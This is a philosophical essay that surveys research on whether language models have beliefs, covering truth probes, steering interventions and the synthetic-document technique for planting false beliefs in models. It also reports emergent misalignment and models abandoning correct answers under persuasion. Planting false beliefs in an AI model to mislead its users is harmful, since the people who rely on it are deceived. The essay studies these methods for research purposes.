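0.2 + 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.45 × (0.1 + 0.3)) = 0.424.

Multiplying these gives A a total of 0.1981. The corresponding scores for B are

0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.46) = 0.5536

and

0.2 + 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.45 × 0.42 + 0.45 × 0.46) = 0.5968,

for a total of 0.3304. The hypotheses started out equal, so A's new credence is 0.1981 / (0.1981 + 0.3304), or 37.5%, and B's is 62.5%.

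B now counts for more, so the average readings have changed. The interpreter works out new averages and scores and applies them to the new credences, which gives 28% for A and 72% for B. Further rounds bring B ever closer to 100%.

### Fixed points and where they lead

The procedure aims at a fixed point, a state that another round would leave unchanged. The correct interpretation should be a fixed point, since no small change to it would make speakers' explanations of their meaning fit better with the rest of what they say. The interpreter only has to start in that fixed point's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which repeated rounds lead to it.

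A town's use of a word can behave the same way. Suppose that every year each person asks three others, chosen at random, whether drizzle counts as rain, and adopts the majority view. If a share *p* of the town says yes this year, the share next year is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. A share of 60% rises to about 65%, then 72%, and eventually 100%. A share of 40% falls to about 35% and eventually to zero. Both unanimous answers are fixed points, and their basins meet at 50%.

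Two towns with similar habits can therefore settle on opposite, stable conventions. Jérémy raises a similar worry about Demski's idea of a system that accepts feedback about itself. The result would depend heavily on the system's initial prior, and nothing guarantees that all self-examining processes will reach the same conclusions about norms. Such disagreement may be harmless when it concerns the meaning of "rain", but it is more troubling if the towns are deciding which arguments to accept.

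In the example with hypotheses A and B, certainty in A is also a fixed point, because a hypothesis with no credence can't gain any. But almost no starting credences lead to it. B scores higher than A whatever the interpreter's credences are, so even an interpreter who starts out 99% sure of A will favour B after seven rounds. The original proposal doesn't include this calculation or the checks that follow.

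### Testing the interpreter

Each round uses the same two remarks. In ordinary Bayesian updating, counting the same evidence twice is a mistake, like becoming surer of a news story by rereading it. Here, repetition raises the probability from 62.5% to 97% by the tenth round, although the speaker has said nothing new. The proposal's defense of the eventual certainty assumes that the two remarks are the entire history. If the interpreter expects more remarks, it should run the procedure separately for each possible future and average the results.

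That defence isn't convincing, because two ambiguous remarks remain ambiguous even if the speaker never says anything else. Treating the procedure as a search for the reading that fits together best would be better. The final 100% then means only that the search selected B, and the interpreter shouldn't use it as a credence when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

Adding a hypothesis on which neither remark means anything creates a more serious problem. Remarks with no meaning can't produce a contradiction, so this hypothesis scores 1 on each remark and 1 in total, compared with B's 0.3304. Suppose it starts with a credence of 1% and A and B share the rest equally. Its credence rises to 3.6% after one round, 24% after three and 55% after five, and approaches 100% with further rounds. The same happens from any starting credence above zero. The interpreter can avoid this result only by giving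 the hypothesis zero credence at the start, which is the kind of dogma Demski hoped to do without.

The reader who proposed the model considered a related worry about hypotheses on which speakers never talk about their own meaning. The reader replied that the average reading of the other remarks can still count against such a hypothesis, because the interpreter uses it in judging every hypothesis. This is true but doesn't resolve the worry. Suppose a hypothesis with negligible starting credence holds that remark 1 certainly means "it's raining" and remark 2 certainly means nothing. It scores 0.504 on remark 1, because the average reading still counts against it, and 1 on remark 2. Its total of 0.504 is again higher than the totals for A and B.

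A commenter on the proposal asked why "it's raining" shouldn't turn out to mean that 2 + 2 = 4, which is always true. The reply was that the interpreter tries to make speakers right about what they mean, not about everything, so someone who claims to be right 60% of the time shouldn't be right every time. But the scoring doesn't enforce this. Given that claim, a meaning that is certainly true has a fit of 0.6, while the meaning that it's raining has only 0.46. Any single remark is more likely to be true than false, so meanings that make each remark true score higher. To penalize readings on which a speaker is right too often, the interpreter would have to compare the speaker's whole record with the claimed 60%.

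One way out is to assume that speakers are trying to communicate something, which would count against both empty and trivial readings. Demski considered a similar suggestion in response to *Learning Normativity*. He agreed that a system must come to see speech as an attempt to communicate, but he didn't want to build that assumption in from the start, because the system might never get beyond its designers' model of communication.

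### What is still held fixed

Defenders of the interpreter model can answer complaints about its details by treating "meaning" as a word whose full explanation comes later. People used the word "water" for whatever that liquid would turn out to be, long before chemists found out what it was. Similarly, the interpreter can interpret speakers' talk about what they mean without yet having a theory of exactly what meaning involves. The speakers' own remarks help the interpreter choose that theory. If they say that important remarks should count for more, the interpreter can adopt a scoring rule that gives those remarks more weight. The initial rule can therefore be incorrect, as long as it is good enough to lead to a better one.

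This would be a real advance on Demski's quantilizers, which couldn't reinterpret feedback. But it works only as long as the interpreter treats the speaker's remarks as meaningful. Once it has concluded that they mean nothing, it will conclude the same about the protest "I did mean something", and the speaker can no longer teach it a better theory of meaning.

The model also takes the interpreter's own beliefs for granted. B won partly because the interpreter already thought rain was likelier than cold, and nothing in the procedure changes that opinion. When the commenter asked what connects a spoken sentence to the interpreter's estimate of rainfall, the answer was that the interpreter already understands its own internal language. The model can therefore explain how a speaker's words get truth conditions for an interpreter whose thoughts already have them, but the objection to *Normativity*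 was about the interpreter's thoughts.

Demski doesn't claim that his framework would hold nothing fixed. The reader who raised the problem about truth conditions had also pointed out that any formal system has assumptions, so it can't revise everything. Demski compared his framework to a programmable computer, whose hardware is rigid but imposes very little on the programs that run on it. Solomonoff induction can also learn a huge variety of programs, but it can never learn to stop using Bayes' rule to choose between them. Demski wants something between the two, a fixed learning system that can learn any way of selecting hypotheses. The reader granted that people are in much the same position, since a person's neurons keep learning in their usual way whatever that person believes about it.

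This explains how a system can be open to revising every rule without being an arbitrary blob of matter. But the fixed part doesn't give the system's states their truth conditions. Hardware runs a program that mistakes low pressure for rain just as reliably as one that doesn't, so it provides no standard for calling either program wrong. Demski seems to have looked for that standard in the process that optimized a state. *Pointing at Normativity*, the sequence in which he collected these essays, continues a couple of years later with *Teleosemantics!*.

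## Tests for beliefs inside language models

Even given a standard of correctness, researchers still have to find out what a particular model believes, and they often do so by looking inside it. Chalmers matches their two main methods, probing and intervention, with his two kinds of principle about content. Probing fits information principles, because researchers look for what causes a state. When they intervene, they change the state and observe the effects, which fits use principles.

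To build a truth probe, researchers give a model hundreds of statements known to be true or false. For each statement, they record the activity in one layer at the final word, which is a list of several thousand numbers. They then look for weights that make the weighted sum of these numbers high for true statements and low for false ones. These weights define a direction in the space of possible activity. If the sum also separates true from false statements that were not used in the fitting, the direction is a candidate for the model's own marker of truth. Researchers can then intervene by pushing the activity along this direction while the model is running. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), such pushes switched models' verdicts between "true" and "false" in almost all cases, except in Qwen.

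Each method is weak on its own. A probe may detect something that only correlates with truth, and an intervention can change what a model says without producing anything much like a belief. Chalmers describes 2022 work in which Meng and colleagues found that a middle layer of GPT-J was crucial for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". When they altered that layer so that the model answered "Rome", it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But after an edit of this kind, the model still doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", whereas a person who thought the tower was in Rome would complete both sentences correctly for that belief.

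### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that draw on both methods. They look inside models partly because bets are no help, since nobody can pay a language model its winnings and it might not care about money anyway. The better a state meets these standards, the more belief-like it is:

- **Accuracy.** What the state indicates should mostly be true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
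- **Coherence.** The readings should be roughly consistent and shouldn't change when someone rewords a sentence. They should also extend to combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading should work for different subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state, in the way that suits a belief, when it works out what to say.

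The accuracy requirement allows individual beliefs to be false because it applies to a kind of state, not to each instance. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain a model's success.

The weather station's R meets two of these standards, because it is accurate about rain and raising it triggers a warning. It fails uniformity because it doesn't apply to any other subject, and it fails part of coherence because the network has no state for "rain or wind".

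Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained early truth probes that were highly accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", none of which contained "not". In an earlier paper, *Still no lie detector for language models*, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, and accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. They also reported a similar failure in another method.

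A later finding by Bürger and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe, suggests what may have gone wrong. Models seem to have two relevant directions, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. In a simplified version, the second direction records whether the sentence would be true without its "not":

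| Statement | First direction | Second direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Penguins can fly | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Penguins cannot fly | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A probe trained on the first two rows cannot separate the directions, so it may well learn their sum. It then classifies every affirmative statement correctly but does no better than chance on the negated ones. If this is what happened, the error came from the probe, and the model's states may have been consistent.

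Coherence by itself doesn't identify beliefs either, because other properties are nearly as coherent as truth. Herrmann and Levinstein give the examples of being believed by most Westerners and being both true and easy to verify. Still, researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident that it is both even and odd.

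### Whether models have one marker of truth

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four standards. They probed the main stream of activity that runs through a model's layers and also single attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did next, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied statements found directions that worked across subjects, as uniformity requires. Single heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal functionalism.

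*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), however, seems to provide evidence against uniformity. It reports that the directions for *correct answers* in different tasks are nearly perpendicular, which explains why a probe trained on one task fails on another.

Both findings could be right. Suppose that each task's direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a task-specific part of length 3, with all these parts perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two tasks' directions is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Averaging the directions for 36 tasks shrinks the task-specific part to length 0.5, and the cosine between the average and the shared part is about 0.89. Varied data would then reveal a common marker that is hard to detect in any single task. Models may or may not be like this, but little about belief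 depends on whether they are. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is a practical requirement. A model that kept track of truth separately for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but they would be hard to read.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) define a belief by its use instead of its truth, as a representation that arises in response to an input and guides the model's behaviour. They gave Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York according to an encyclopedia, and then asked for the capital. While the model reasoned, they took its internal state at each layer and step, inserted it into a separate prompt that began "Sure, I'll tell you about", and checked whether the model went on to mention Paris or New York.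 The dominance of an answer is the share of layers and steps at which it came up. The difference in dominance between the two candidates predicted the final answer, and amplifying one candidate successfully steered the final answer 66.7% to 85.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that something inside the model leads to its answer, but "New York" is a name, and a name can't be true or false. A model whose reasoning includes "the capital is certainly not New York" also represents New York. Averaging over a long stretch of reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

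Friedman and Duede raise a different worry, that a probe is too coarse to distinguish belief from *acceptance*. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly consistent, but belief responds to evidence and stays much the same when the practical stakes change. Some of Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' prompts told the model to treat the user's word as absolutely authoritative, and a person who answered "New York" in those circumstances would probably only be accepting it. Friedman and Duede therefore conclude that researchers need to observe a model's behaviour in many settings.

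### Planting a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied behaviour and inner states together by giving models false beliefs. They wrote detailed descriptions of worlds in which a false claim was true, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another model turned each description into news articles, textbook passages and other documents. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried persuasive prompts and editing the weights directly.

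They planted 24 falsehoods, one at a time, and ran three kinds of test:

- **Generality.** They gave the model tasks on which the falsehood had a bearing, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a bakery, or estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment.
- **Robustness.** They warned the model that its training had included something false and told it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the falsehood, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
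- **Internal representation.** They used ordinary truth probes, and then a stricter kind that searched for *any* direction separating planted falsehoods from truths.

The direct edits did badly throughout. Prompted models applied the falsehoods in new tasks, and the ordinary truth probes mostly classified the falsehoods as true, yet these models often gave them up under pressure. So a good result on an ordinary truth probe doesn't show that a model will stand by a claim. Training on documents worked much better, but how well depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

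| Kind of falsehood | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Largely held up under pressure; the strict probes detected none |
| A conceivable earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Largely held up under pressure; the strict probes missed 3 of 5 |
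| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Largely held up under pressure, but the strict probes detected it |
| A blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often fragile under criticism, and the strict probes detected it |

The untrained model already found many of the events in the top row plausible, so success there is less impressive than success with the subtle errors. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) had almost no effect on six falsehoods planted in Qwen3-32B. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F.

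For the strict test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each probe had to work on a topic left out of its training data. But a probe can detect a planted falsehood without detecting disbelief. One of these probes relied partly on features for how normal a text is, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Similarly, a person might remember a fact as strange and still believe it completely.

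### Playing a part

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ran similar tests on models playing historical figures. Darwin, for instance, would have said that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The researchers scaled the probe's readings so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, and measured how much training raised the scores of certain false statements.

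They compared three kinds of training. One used 300 questions with answers in character. Another, called Open Character Training, also taught the model a written account of the character's outlook. The third produced *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training on harmful material makes a model behave badly in general. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Shift in truth reading | Stands by the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
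|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The claims in the first two rows are ones the character would have believed. In the third, the shift is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, while the other two figures cover a wider range of claims, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, Open Character Training made models defend their claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, with less than half the shift in the truth reading. Either those models were firmly playing a role, or the probe missed much of what had changed. The misaligned model's truth direction had turned by about 55 degrees, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each retrained model.

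In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get a model to believe whatever falsehood they put in a marked place in its prompt. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the falsehood without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The original Qwen3-8B did so 9% of the time on simple questions. When it went along with the falsehood, it almost always said that it came from the prompt, which looks much more like acceptance than belief. After training on documents about 10,000 other false facts, the rate was 86%, though the model abandoned the falsehood more easily when challenged than models trained on one particular falsehood did. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also stopped appearing in its internal activity.

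Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, and the rate rose further. They acknowledge that this made the measurement less trustworthy. A model can learn to stop saying "according to the prompt" without changing its beliefs.

### How easily answers give way

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to talk six models out of correct answers with messages that used repetition, argument, claims to authority and appeals to emotion. After each message they asked the original yes-or-no question separately, without adding the question or its answer to the conversation, because a model may politely reject an argument and still change its answer. They scored each model by the share of cases in which it had not switched from a right answer to a wrong one after four messages.

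GPT-4o-mini scored 71.7% on average, Llama 3.3-70B 21.7% and the small Llama 3.2-3B only 3.5%. Larger models did not always score higher, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3% and the 72-billion-parameter version 32.5%. Medical answers were the easiest to overturn. Asking models to state their confidence made them abandon their answers sooner. Extra training on examples of persuasion raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 98.6% but left the Llama models below 14%.

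These are older models. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found that some recent ones were more stable, but these too eventually gave up basic commitments in science, history, geography, biology or mathematics. The researchers conclude that models, unlike humans, lack core beliefs on which the rest of a worldview depends, much like Wittgenstein's hinges. But a model that concedes that the earth is flat has given up its commitment only for that conversation. Its weights don't change, and it will normally describe a round earth in the next one.

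Oddly, Llama 3.3-70B abandoned most of its true answers under Huang and colleagues' pressure but defended planted falsehoods through four turns of debate with Slocum and colleagues' critic. The tests differ in many ways, including how they measured belief, so these results don't prove that planted beliefs are firmer than ordinary ones. The thousands of documents that came with the planted falsehoods may have helped the model defend them by giving it supporting details to cite.

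Some inconsistency appears without any pressure. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' beliefs stay consistent as a text grows longer. They used multiple-choice questions on which any option was acceptable, so that a model couldn't do well just by being good at the task. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical failures, so belief consistency and surface consistency may be different.

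### Whether incoherence rules out belief

The model that learned the inverse cube law uses it to solve physics problems, but when someone asks it to find the mistake in a passage that states the law, it correctly names the law. One could say that it believes the law, that it doesn't, or that it believes different things in different settings.

A defender of constitutive rules needn't deny that the physics model has beliefs. Oza excluded only obvious and wholesale illogicality, and this model is sensible about most things. Brandom's scorekeeper would attribute both commitments to the model and deny that it is entitled to either, so on this view the incoherent model still has beliefs, though bad ones. Davidson and Lewis make coherence a condition of having any beliefs, but they apply it to a system as a whole. Chalmers suggests that a stable wrong answer indicates a false belief, whereas answers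 that vary with the prompt may indicate what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". Friedman and Duede mention fragmentation, on which a thinker has different beliefs available in different contexts. That fits the physics model well, because the kind of question predicts which answer it will give.

Departures from Bayes' rule are even weaker evidence that a model lacks credences. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* reports that models often update on evidence by a rule of thumb, and that this frequently works better than applying Bayes' rule exactly to their own probabilities. The paper's explanation is that those probabilities describe the world badly. In a made-up example, a model assigns rain a 30% chance and estimates that the barometer falls on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. When the barometer falls, Bayes' rule requires the model to raise the chance of rain to 0.27/(0.27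 + 0.07), or 79%. If the barometer really falls on 40% of dry days, the right figure is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.28), or 49%. A model that puts the chance at 50% has broken the rule but is nearly right, so breaking the rule is a poor reason to deny that it has a credence.

When the smallest Llama model changed its answer, however, it usually did so after the first message. The hypothesis that it agrees with whoever spoke last predicts this at least as well as any account of what it believes. So conflicting answers count against belief only when a simpler description accounts for them. By this test, the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder studied had credences.

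### Whether a planted falsehood is a belief

Suppose a planted falsehood passes every test. The model writes oven code that sets the temperature to 450°F and defends the figure in debate, and no probe can distinguish the falsehood from ordinary knowledge. The constitutive rules don't require a belief to be true, so the falsehood counts as a belief if any state of the model does. Hofweber and colleagues would also require that truth be its standard of correctness. Training on documents rewards only prediction, but the model had already been trained on its answers before the falsehood was planted, and the falsehood now plays the same role as the model's other views.

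Interpretationists should also accept that the model holds the belief, since no rival account explains the code, the bakery advice and the arguments so simply. The 40,000 documents meet even Williams's demand for good reasons, because someone who had read nothing else about baking could reasonably believe them. Belief in the inverse cube law is harder to defend this way, because the model has also read a lot of ordinary physics.

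On Brandom's account, the model's claim about cakes expresses a commitment, and the model even gives reasons when someone challenges it. Anyone who knows where the documents came from will deny that the model is entitled to the claim. Whether the commitment is the model's *own* is still just as disputed, and no probe could settle the question.

Teleosemantics is harder to apply, because its verdict depends on which training counts as selection. Training shaped the new state to match documents that someone had deliberately filled with a falsehood. If only that training counts, the state's function is to predict those documents. It does this perfectly, so it would be correct, which is hard to accept when cakes baked at 450°F burn. A better answer compares the state to a honeybee's dance, which can be false even if no bee has danced it before. The model's ways of representing cakes and temperatures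 got their functions in earlier training. The planted state combines them in a new way, and its truth condition is that cakes usually bake at 450°F. It is therefore a false belief, as common sense suggests. This answer assumes that the earlier training gave those representations functions concerning cakes and not just the word "cake", a point on which Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree with their critics.

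An account that leaves every rule open to revision has no reason to exclude the planted belief, but the case should be awkward for it, because extra thinking did almost nothing to dislodge such beliefs. If a state's content depends on correction, the correction here would have to come from outside the model, from someone who tried the recipe.

### Results that fit every account

Most of these results would be the same whichever account of content is right. A probe sorts true statements from false ones, and steering flips the verdicts, whether the state gets its content from rules, interpretation, correction by others or a history of selection. The lucky network would get the same result on every test as the trained model whose weights it shares, because none of the tests depends on a model's history.

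The tests also provide little evidence about *which* content a state has. A model that believes "cakes bake at 450°F" and one that believes "the texts say that cakes bake at 450°F" would write the same oven code and give the same answers in a debate. To tell these beliefs apart, researchers need statements on which truth and common opinion disagree, such as Sturgeon and colleagues' historical falsehoods. After the model was trained on answers in character, those falsehoods scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true. That training had raised their score by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it. A direction that tracked only truth in a well-informed model should have put them close to 0.

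The model may be unsure about the aether, or the probe may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in print, a possibility that Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. A natural test is to compare these statements with falsehoods on the same topics that nobody in Darwin's day believed. If those falsehoods scored just as high in the original model, the readings would reflect uncertainty about the topic or a poor probe. If they scored much lower, the direction would at least partly track what people have said.
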